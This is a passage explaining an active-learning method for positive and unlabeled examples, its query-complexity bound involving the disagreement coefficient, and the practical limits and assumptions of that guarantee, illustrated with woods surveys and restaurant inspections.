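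The halving method requires a reliable answer from every visit. In *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, an expert recognises a positive with probability ω, and otherwise gives the same blank reply as for a negative. If ω is 0.5, five visits to occupied woods produce no sighting about 3 percent of the time, so the surveyor has to try several similar woods before moving the threshold. With a known prevalence π, the method works as follows:

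1. Keep every candidate rule that flags at most about a share π of the population.
2. Ask only about cases on which the remaining rules disagree.
3. After each confirmed positive, discard the rules that reject it. After a blank reply, discard nothing.
4. Stop when the rules disagree about no more than a share ε of cases, and use any one of them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has an error rate of at most ε. The number of questions grows no faster than

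ln(1/ε) · θ² · [d · ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ω.

Here d measures how complex the rules are. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how quickly the area of disagreement shrinks as the rules become more alike, and it is 2 for a single threshold. The comparable bound for ordinary active learning has θ in place of θ²/ω. The number of random questions needed is proportional to 1/(πε), so reducing the error from 1 to 0.1 percent takes ten times as many of them, while the active bound rises by a little more than half.

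If π is unknown, the method must first estimate ω, which adds a term proportional to 1/π² to the number of questions. For a prevalence of 1 percent that factor is 10,000, so the estimate could require more questions than the method saves later. The constants in the proof are also large. For a single threshold with a known π, ω = 0.5, an error of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, they give a bound of about 200,000 questions. The result describes how the number of questions grows, but a deployer couldn't use it to decide how many to plan for.

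The guarantee also requires that one of the candidate rules be perfectly correct, that the expert be equally likely to recognise every positive, and that no single combination of feature values make up a noticeable share of the population. The restaurant example fails the first and third conditions. A tenth of the restaurants on each side of the city violate regulations, so no rule based on side can be perfectly correct. Side is also the only feature, and each side has half of all restaurants.
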